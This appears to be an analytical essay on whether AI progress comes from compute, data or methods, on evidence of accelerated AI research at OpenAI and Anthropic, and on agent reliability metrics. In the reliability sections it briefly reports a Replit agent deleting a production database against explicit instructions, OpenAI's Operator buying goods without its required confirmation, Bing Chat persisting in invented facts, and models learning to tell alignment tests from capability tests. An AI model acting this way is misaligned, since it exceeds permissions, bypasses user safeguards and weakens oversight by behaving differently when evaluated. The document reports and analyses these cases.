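The experiments were very small by current standards. Training Llama 3's largest model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four million times as much, and Patel and Han give reasons to expect a different ratio at that size. Poor text does more harm to a small model, which has little capacity, than to a large one, which can take in a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and repeating it dozens of times works worse than using a bigger, less filtered collection. The smaller supply of text matters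 more because leading developers want smaller models that are cheaper to run, so they train on up to 100 times as much text per parameter as would minimize the loss for a given amount of training compute.

The study probably also undervalues work on models. Much of that work made larger runs possible by keeping training stable or fitting it into the available memory. A comparison at equal FLOP doesn't count the benefit of FlashAttention, for example, which speeds up training without reducing the arithmetic.

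Six years of data work clearly improved small models more than six years of published model design did. It is less clear whether developers can keep improving data at that rate. The supply of internet text to curate is limited, and the experiments did not test whether synthetic text, written by other models, can extend it without harming the result. Patel and Han have no particular reason to think it can't, but they consider the question crucial.

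### Methods that only pay off at scale

Some methods change the slope of the scaling law as well as its height. Setting the old and new losses equal, with the same E for both, gives

$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} = \left(\frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/b_{\text{old}}} C_{\text{new}}^{\,b_{\text{new}}/b_{\text{old}}-1}$$

If b doesn't change, the last term is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If b rises from 0.05 to 0.06 (again, invented values), the gain grows by a factor of about 1.6 with every tenfold increase in compute. A method that gives no gain at 10²⁰ FLOP then gives a tenfold gain at 10²⁵ FLOP.

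Hans Gundlach and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier statistical estimate put the efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000. They tested the period's main innovations in small models and could account for less than a factor of 10. Innovations they took from the literature added less than another factor of 10. They then trained models at several scales to compare transformers, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM networks. The transformer's loss fell with a steeper exponent, so its advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to large runs, they could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from this one design change. The gains from many of the other innovations depended little on scale.

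The total is extrapolated from small experiments to much larger runs, so its exact size is uncertain. But it makes it hard to split progress neatly into compute and methods. Transformers would have saved little without the compute, and the same compute spent on LSTMs would have achieved far less, so most of the gain can be attributed to either one.

Davidson shows that the split of credit between compute and methods depends on how the gain is calculated. In his hypothetical example, mixture-of-experts models reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in small runs and 4 in large ones. If a company discovers the technique when its runs use 10²² FLOP but measures the benefit after scaling up to 10²⁵, it finds a factor of 4 and credits the technique. The gain would have been much smaller if the company's compute had not grown.

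The bias shrinks when companies measure more often. Suppose, using more of Davidson's made-up numbers, that a company's best model used 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the newer model, the usual calculation gives a gain of 3.3. Davidson's alternative is to train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match this smaller model, the gain is 2.5. The distortion is modest because compute only tripled between the company's two best models. It was enormous over the 11 years that Gundlach and colleagues covered, when the biggest runs grew by many orders of magnitude.

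### Why OpenAI's losses started falling faster

OpenAI's published losses cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the chart uses natural logarithms. The typical (geometric mean) probability a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

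Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to these losses, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it. In the nine months to November, the fitted loss fell by more than it would have in five years at the old rate.

More compute alone would not normally do this. If effective compute (actual compute times the gain from better methods) grows exponentially at a rate g, the scaling law gives

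$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\,b\,g\,(L-E)$$

The remaining loss L − E shrinks over time, so under steady growth the loss falls more slowly each year. For it to fall seven times as fast, g has to rise at least sevenfold. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow more than 2,000-fold a year, which is implausible. If it had been growing by only 50% a year, it would have to grow 17-fold a year, which a company could manage for a while with a bigger cluster and some better methods. The acceleration is therefore less surprising if OpenAI scaled up its pretraining slowly before 2026.

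The measurements may exaggerate the break. On Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has a 5% higher loss per token. At GPT-4's level, that increase would hide more than two years of progress at the old rate and make the early years look too flat. The tokenizer change could not produce the later fall unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, partly because OpenAI admits its test set is small.

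Ord also objects that newer models train with more focus on code, which is what OpenAI tested. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, using only text from after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and the choice among them barely changed the estimated relation between loss and capability. This weakens Ord's objection, although OpenAI's mix of training data could still be unusual.

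Broad capability scores show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a tentative explanation from METR, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Pretraining loss depends on predicting one token at a time, while a benchmark usually lets the model reason at length before answering. OpenAI could have steadily improved its models' use of long reasoning through reinforcement learning while its base models did not improve, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 suggests. The newer base models might then be much better predictors but not yet use long reasoning equally well. METR gave this note less review than its regular reports.

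### Did OpenAI's pretraining stall?

The forum user gw's explanation is that progress stalled for two years, then OpenAI suddenly put stored-up research and idle compute to use. This fits the equation above well, because a stall lowers the earlier growth rate and a large backlog raises the later one for a time. gw points to OpenAI president Greg Brockman's description of a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. By gw's count, five to six months separated Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time for another scale-up in between. gw faults METR's analysis for leaving this explanation out.

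The idea of a backlog is still a conjecture. Brockman's description, if taken at face value, supports it but does not show how much of the fall came from old research, new research or extra chips. gw calls the stall common knowledge, which is weak evidence.

Some older, independent evidence suggests that pretraining had run into problems. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) noted reports that pretraining had delivered disappointing returns or had been hard to scale up. Most of those reports attributed this to a shortage of reasonably good data, but Redwood thought low returns from more pretraining could explain the public evidence equally well. The two largest pretraining runs it knew of, for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, had not produced models that seemed qualitatively much better than models trained with much less compute.

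GPT-4.5 complicates the claim that OpenAI could not scale up its models. OpenAI released this unusually large model in February 2025, and on the chart its loss is similar to that of GPT-5.5, released in 2026. Yet between the two, OpenAI based GPT-5.2 on a weaker predictor. The company may have been able to pretrain bigger models but unable to afford to turn them into products until its hardware, serving software or methods improved. Redwood noted that OpenAI had probably not applied reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 very effectively because doing so was inconvenient, and a very large model is also slow and expensive to serve. This would also be a lag of software and integration behind compute, though a different one from a failed training run.

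If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once it has used up its backlog of old research and idle chips, whereas a lasting acceleration of research would keep loss falling quickly. The steep stretch in METR's fit is too short to tell which is happening. Larsen, Lifland and Westover point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a cap on loss could create a similar backlog on purpose, since researchers would keep finding improvements they were not allowed to use.

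In December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve beside OpenAI's, and loss falls over time at both companies. The levels are hard to compare because the companies' models differ in tokenizers and training data, so the timing of changes is a better guide. A stalled program at OpenAI would not have directly affected Anthropic's losses, whereas methods that spread through the whole industry should speed up progress at both companies at roughly the same time. Even if both curves changed together, the cause would be uncertain, because both companies also received new generations of chips in the same period.

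### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's acceleration is visible in its models' capability scores. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, from August to October 2026, reading internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewing about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

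The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) report METR's results as follows.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
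| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| The team's overall judgment | about 2 times, though nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Varying the assumed distribution of task difficulty moves the estimate across the whole range in the second row, and METR found that most of the alternative distributions fit the data about equally well. METR suggested that the drop to 1.4 may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make its later pace look faster.

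In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph without the mid-sized Sonnet models to see how much depended on the trend lines. A jump at the arrival of Mythos, a new and larger class of model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, fit the data quite well. A jump would be a one-time gain. Todd had earlier suggested, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. METR rejected a jump alone as the explanation and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

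METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in the change in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. This is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress at twice the earlier pace, which applies only if AI's work on research, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, plausibly caused the speed-up.

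### How much could agents have contributed?

In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR considered the polls very loose evidence. Records of merged code are somewhat better. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If agents write longer programs for the same purpose, the true figure is lower. Others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

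To allow for the chips that experiments need, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labor}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

With research compute fixed, labor would have to rise 3.5-fold to double the pace of progress, and a 12-fold increase would nearly quadruple it. METR estimates that progress is only about twice as fast, so either the employees overestimate their speed or research compute limits them more than the formula implies.

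Tadepalli mainly argues that research compute probably did not stay fixed. When agents make researchers more productive, each chip that runs their experiments also becomes more valuable, so the company has a strong reason to use more chips for research. If labor and research compute both doubled, progress would double. Doubling labor alone would have raised it by only 46%, so Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

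This does not contradict METR's finding about training compute, since a company can run more experiments without training its main models on more chips. But Tadepalli's argument starts from an incentive, and the public record doesn't show that Anthropic acted on it to this extent. No amount of data would fully settle what caused the extra progress, either. If Anthropic added research chips because agents had made them useful, one can fairly credit the agents, the chips, or both.

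### Late reinforcement learning as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation doesn't involve agents. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the forum user nostalgebraist points out that industry-wide progress had already accelerated once. In 2024, when reasoning models appeared, the best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast. Epoch AI dates the change to April and puts the increase in speed at 90%. But nostalgebraist finds that the acceleration was at OpenAI, whose models then led the field for a time. Scores for Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025.

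OpenAI and Anthropic each had one doubling, at different times. Most observers attributed OpenAI's to large-scale reinforcement learning. No one attributed it to coding agents, which were not good enough in 2024. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's doubling should have a different cause, when Anthropic could have started using the same technique later.

Other evidence links reinforcement learning to the first acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted results that had not been used to fit them, on four measures of capability. On three measures, the best predictions came from using one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models showed an immediate jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models. The fourth measure, which allows a model five attempts at a programming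 problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused reinforcement learning on that kind of task, though it had only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

Two details make nostalgebraist's account more plausible. First, METR thinks that factors other than AI were important in late 2025, when the trend changed. If AI became the main cause only later, its contribution must have grown about as fast as the others faded, or the slope should have changed again. A single cause with a lasting effect would explain the trend without this coincidence, although data this noisy could easily hide a second change. Second, OpenAI's capability scores show no second break in 2026, even though its researchers also rely heavily on agents.

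One objection to the reinforcement learning explanation is that Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, months before its trend changed. The explanation therefore holds only if the company adopted the technique early and scaled it up late, and outsiders can't check when it scaled up. The explanation also leaves out what METR saw in the internal data and interviews. Both explanations could be partly true. Reinforcement learning could have caused the change in late 2025, and agents could then have sustained a pace that would otherwise have slowed.

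Even if nostalgebraist is right, it isn't obvious whether reinforcement learning counts as more compute or a better method. The essay *METR Time Horizons* argues for a better method. The length of tasks agents could complete and the compute used had both grown three- to fourfold a year. Task lengths then began doubling every three and a half months, while spending on compute grew no faster than before. After two years at that rate, agents would complete tasks about ten times as long as on the old trend, with essentially no increase in compute spending beyond its own earlier trend.

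Reinforcement learning started with very little compute. A developer could increase that amount a hundredfold in two years by shifting chips from other work, without its total compute growing any faster. If recent gains came from this increase, they depended on compute, and the developer cannot repeat it once reinforcement learning takes up most of the cluster.

### The figures that would decide between them

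The most useful missing number is each model's training compute, with pretraining and reinforcement learning listed separately. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against FLOP instead of dates. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, the improvement would have come from more compute, perhaps after a period in which OpenAI didn't scale up. If they lay well below it, much of the improvement would have come from better methods.

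Data on how much reinforcement learning Anthropic used for each model would directly test nostalgebraist's account. A sudden increase in late 2025 would support it, while a smooth increase since 2024 would make agents or other new methods more likely causes. Anthropic has begun to release data on how it divides its chips, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but testing Tadepalli's argument requires figures for research compute and headcount in every quarter since early 2024.

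Researchers need ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method, to tell whether the method would have worked without the extra chips. Compute figures alone can't show this, and the ablations have to be run at several scales. A company could train its 2024, 2025 and 2026 recipes at 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP and publish all the curves. Roughly parallel curves would mean that the newer methods help at any size, while curves that spread apart would mean that much of the benefit came from scale. The full grid would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama 3's largest run. Testing all the models on the same text and reporting loss per byte instead of per token would also keep tokenizer differences from skewing the comparison.

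METR has already seen some internal figures of this kind. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained quite uncertain how to combine it.

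## Whether agents become reliable as they become capable

Most benchmarks report an agent's average success rate, often from a single run of each task. Someone who leaves an agent to work alone also needs it to finish long tasks repeatedly without a fatal mistake.

### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the result. The agent then completes the task with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

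This arithmetic treats the steps as independent and every error as final, but agents notice and repair many of their errors, for example when a test fails. If an agent repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage and it completes 100 steps 90% of the time, although it makes as many mistakes as before. But to repair an error, an agent has to notice it and be able to undo it. Tests expose a broken program quickly, but an agent that has misread what its user wanted may get no warning, and it can't take back a payment.

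Errors can also lead to more errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Bing Chat stuck to invented facts when users corrected it, and how its behaviour drifted over long conversations. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. So pⁿ can be too pessimistic if the agent recovers from its early mistakes, or too optimistic if it builds on them.

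### One success in five, or five in five

Evaluators who run a task k times can report pass@k, the chance that at least one run succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all of them do. Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on both.

| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Always solves four tasks in five, never the fifth | 80% | 80% | 80% |

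Real agents fall in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass@k was therefore about two thirds and its pass^k about one third. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6 on 19 software tasks that take a person more than eight hours. It solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member.

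Which number matters depends on who checks the result. Pass@5 is a fair guide for a programmer with a good set of tests, who can run an agent five times and keep the version that passes, but not for an airline passenger, who gets one answer and has to rely on it. The second agent in the table is also easier to use than the first, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

### Twelve measures and a deleted database

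Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton borrowed their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers ask whether a system behaves the same way each time, copes with disturbances, fails predictably, and does limited damage when it fails. The researchers turned these four dimensions into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the mix of actions, in the order of actions, and in cost and time |
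| Robustness | How much success drops with tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions |
| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results (calibration), separates successes from failures (discrimination), and does both together (the Brier score) |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm its violations do |

In July 2025 a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database, the live data that software runs on, despite explicit instructions forbidding such changes. In a success rate, this counts as one failed task, no worse than a badly formatted answer. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a test of harm severity would have revealed the danger, and that rewording the instructions would have shown whether the ban held. They didn't test Replit's product, so this is a judgment in hindsight. A simpler remedy is not to give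 an agent permission to delete the database.

Other failures did less damage but were just as hard to foresee. A newspaper columnist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought some for $31.43 without the confirmation that OpenAI's safeguard required. Ten journalists asked New York City's chatbot for businesses the same question and got different wrong answers. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay, so a company that deploys an agent may have to pay for the agent's mistakes.

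### What the Princeton tests found

The researchers used two benchmarks to test 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between April 2024 and December 2025. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

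Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers then had GPT-4o reword every instruction in five ways, made some tool calls fail, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

Accuracy rose steadily from older to newer models, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The conference version of the study, which covers 15 models, also concludes that they have become "only slightly more reliable".

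Consistency was low, with scores for getting the same outcome each time ranging from 30% to 75%. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and the number of tokens they used varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones from the same family, or more so. The researchers suggest that a larger model varies more because it has more ways to solve a task.

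Most models handled tool faults and changed formats well, but many did noticeably worse when the instruction was reworded. This is odd, because a server error seems like a bigger obstacle than casual wording.

Calibration improved in recent models, most clearly in Anthropic's. But even a well-calibrated agent's confidence may not show which answers to check. An agent that reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, mostly got worse on GAIA while improving on τ-bench. On one of the benchmarks, most models' discrimination was no better than chance.

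Recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare disaster. These results may overstate how well the newest models follow rules. According to a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, recent models are getting better at telling tests of their alignment from tests of their capability, often because the environment looks fake, as a simulated airline desk could.

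### Checking the consistency score

Reliability could appear to lag partly because of how the study measures consistency. For one task with K runs, its formula for outcome consistency is

$$C = 1-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)},\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(y_k-\hat p)^2$$

Here y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. The published version adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If all five runs agree, the variance is zero and C is 1.

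The study's appendix describes an airline agent that approves a refund in three runs out of five and denies it in the other two. Counting approval as success, p̂ is 0.6 and the squared differences from it sum to 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.2. Dividing by four gives a variance of 0.3, and dividing that by p̂(1 − p̂), or 0.24, gives 1.25. C is 1 minus this ratio, or −0.25, although the paper states that every score lies between 0 and 1.

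Any mix of successes and failures over five runs gives the same −0.25, because the squared differences always add up to K·p̂(1 − p̂). If negative values count as zero, the average over all tasks is the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome, which fits the appendix's verbal explanation. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never the others scores 1, while an agent that solves every task in three of five runs scores 0.

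But an agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect score on this measure. If an agent has the same 20% chance of success on every task, all five runs have the same outcome on about 33% of tasks, nearly always because they all failed. That share falls to 6% at a 50% chance of success and returns to 33% at 80%. An agent's success rate could therefore rise from 20% to 80% without any gain in outcome consistency, while its pass^5 rose from 0.03% to 33%.

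This would help explain why small models look as consistent as large ones. It would also fit the study's finding that harder tasks made some models more consistent and others less, since a weak model fails the hard tasks every time while a stronger one sometimes solves them. The published averages don't show how much of the reliability gap comes from this effect. Outcome consistency makes up only a third of the consistency dimension, which makes up a third of the overall score.

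The Brier score, which alone determines the predictability dimension, is biased in the opposite direction. It is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that always reports its average success rate as its confidence scores 0.75 if that rate is 50% and 0.91 if it is 90%. Higher accuracy can therefore raise the score even if the agent gets no better at recognizing its mistakes, which makes the small gains in overall reliability somewhat less impressive.

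### Other weak points in the study

The high scores for handling tool faults may say little about the agents. In the appendix's pseudocode, each tool call has a 20% chance of a fault. The testing software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. An error reaches the agent only if all three retries fail, which happens in

$$0.2\times0.7\times0.5\times0.3 = 2.1\%$$

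of calls. An agent that makes 20 calls has about a one in three chance of meeting any error at all.

On the other hand, the reworded instructions may be harder than they sound. The study's standard setting imitates hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version leaves out the country and asks about the "capital city where eiffel tower is". Both refer to Paris, but losing a detail like this could sometimes change the task, and the agent would be blamed for the different answer.

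The comparison between old and new models isn't quite even either. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where they could. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so they ran with their makers' defaults. Several of the newest models are reasoning models, and the defaults may have made them look less consistent than their predecessors. But reasoning models were still generally more reliable than the others, so the difference in settings can't fully explain the results.

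On τ-bench, each of the 26 tasks accounts for almost four percentage points, so a modest improvement from one model to another is hard to distinguish from luck.

A reviewer on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, strongly recommended the paper but questioned several of its choices. The overall score weights its parts equally, although a bank cares more about harm than about steady costs. Some metrics may count the same quality twice. The agents report their own confidence, which depends on how they are asked. An AI model judges how harmful their mistakes are, but no one has established how reliable that model is as a judge.

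Rabanser and colleagues had answered or conceded much of this in the paper. They invite users to choose their own weights, and they list the AI judge as a limitation. They defend self-reported confidence on the grounds that ordinary customers of the leading models can't see the internal probabilities that better methods need. They also chose their metrics before running the experiments, so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence the choice.

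Their answer to a more basic objection is less convincing. The objection is that reliability may need no separate attention, because a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent. They reply that agents are far from perfect and that harder benchmarks will keep appearing. That is true of benchmarks, but a fixed job, such as handling an airline's refund requests, doesn't get harder each year, so accuracy on it can rise until the remaining failures are too few to matter.

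### The same models at 50% and 80% success

The 14-model study includes no model newer than December 2025. METR's time horizons extend into 2026 and offer a different test of whether reliability follows capability. For each agent, METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and uses it to estimate the task lengths at which the agent succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. If reliability were falling behind, the 80% horizon should grow more slowly than the 50% horizon.

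In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the 80% horizon was about five times shorter than the 50% horizon and grew at a similar rate, with the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months. If an agent ran a constant risk of failure per minute of work, its 80% horizon would be only 3.1 times shorter. The wider gap suggests that tasks differ in kind, so that some short ones defeat an agent that can handle much longer ones. GPT-5's split into tasks it always solved and tasks it never solved also suggests this.

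The gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons may have widened in 2026. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and 63 minutes for 80%, a nearly 14-fold gap. In the comments under *METR time horizons now 10x year*, one reader called the divergence a big break from the past, when the two horizons had moved together. Another thought the 80% horizon had risen quickly while developers were scaling up reinforcement learning, then returned to its earlier, slower growth.

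A widening gap would support the Princeton conclusion, but the evidence for it is weak. *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a forum comment on an earlier result, argued that chance could explain the numbers. The best agents' 50% horizons also depend on very few tasks. Only 19 software tasks are longer than eight hours, so a couple of lucky successes can change the estimate substantially, while the 80% horizon falls among shorter tasks. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, after publishing the Opus 4.6 figures. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

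METR's next update came in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's staff add that these capabilities have become harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. Models did less well on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures of capability also matter for reliability. Where no automatic check exists, an agent gets little help in finding its own mistakes, and developers can't easily train them away with reinforcement learning.

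### How many nines

A dependable tool must succeed far more than 80% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues think unsupervised, high-stakes work requires 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering, and they doubt that language-model agents are on track to reach that level. They expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, for which reliable human times are hard to get. A few faulty tasks could also distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble those at 50% and 80%, but the horizons themselves would be much shorter. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, extending the usual curve, which is S-shaped in the logarithm of task length, makes the 99% horizon about 200 times shorter than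 the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that is less than five minutes. If the agent instead had a constant risk of failure per minute of work, its 99% horizon would be 14 minutes.

Steady growth in horizons still adds nines of reliability fairly quickly. Under the constant-risk assumption, doubling the horizon halves an agent's failure rate on any short task, so each extra nine, a tenfold cut in failures, takes 3.3 doublings. That is nearly two years at the original pace of seven months per doubling. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, and at that pace each nine takes about ten months. The older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days for the same period, so the estimate depends somewhat on which tasks METR uses.

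An agent with a 16-hour horizon would fail about 4% of one-hour tasks under this assumption. At the faster pace, agents would reach 99.9% success on such tasks in 16 months and 99.999% in about three years. These estimates are optimistic, since the measured curves are flatter than constant risk implies, and many of the remaining failures may come from tasks the agent can't do at all. But the calculation is consistent with the Princeton researchers' view that each additional nine of reliability is as hard as the last. The disagreement is over how long each nine takes, which a study that ends in 2025 can't settle.

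In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. Naam compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. METR had not measured all these models, so Naam estimated their horizons from Epoch AI's capability index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also put the best model available on September 1 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. By those ratios, agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

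Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, while a company's own researcher already knows the code and finishes sooner. METR therefore warns that its figures probably overstate how long its tasks would take someone who does such work every day. That difference hardly accounts for a factor of 33. METR's tasks are also self-contained and well specified, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

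Impossible tasks could account for more of the gap, an objection Naam's addendum takes up. Suppose nobody could complete 15% of the requests inside a company as written. An agent would then have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon. An internal figure of 12 minutes may therefore reflect the requests as much as the agent, although a user who writes unclear requests will find the agent unreliable either way.

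### What a better scaffold adds

Engineers can make an agent more reliable without changing the model by adding checks, retries and handoffs to a person. How much this helps depends on the kind of failure. In the following example, with invented numbers, a program checks each answer and rejects 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. After three rejections, the task goes to a person.

| Agent, with 80% average success | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Passed to a person |
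|---|---|---|---|
| No check, one attempt | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Check, one attempt | 76% | 2% | 22% |
| Check, up to three attempts, equal chance on every task | 96% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Check, up to three attempts, always fails the same tasks | 80% | 5.4% | 14.6% |

Retries turn an inconsistent agent into quite a good one, using about 1.3 attempts per task. They don't help with tasks the agent always fails, and they give its wrong answers more chances to pass the check. An engineer therefore has to know why the agent fails before choosing a remedy. Retries also depend on having a way to check the answers, which is easier for code with tests than for work that takes judgment.

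Evidence from real scaffolds is harder to quantify. In February 2026 METR measured time horizons with Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agent products. METR now tests each new model on a small set of tasks and picks a scaffold from a list that includes these two and the simpler ReAct and Triframe. Apparently none is the obvious choice for every model. METR's tasks would also miss some features of a product's scaffold, such as asking the user a question or waiting for approval.

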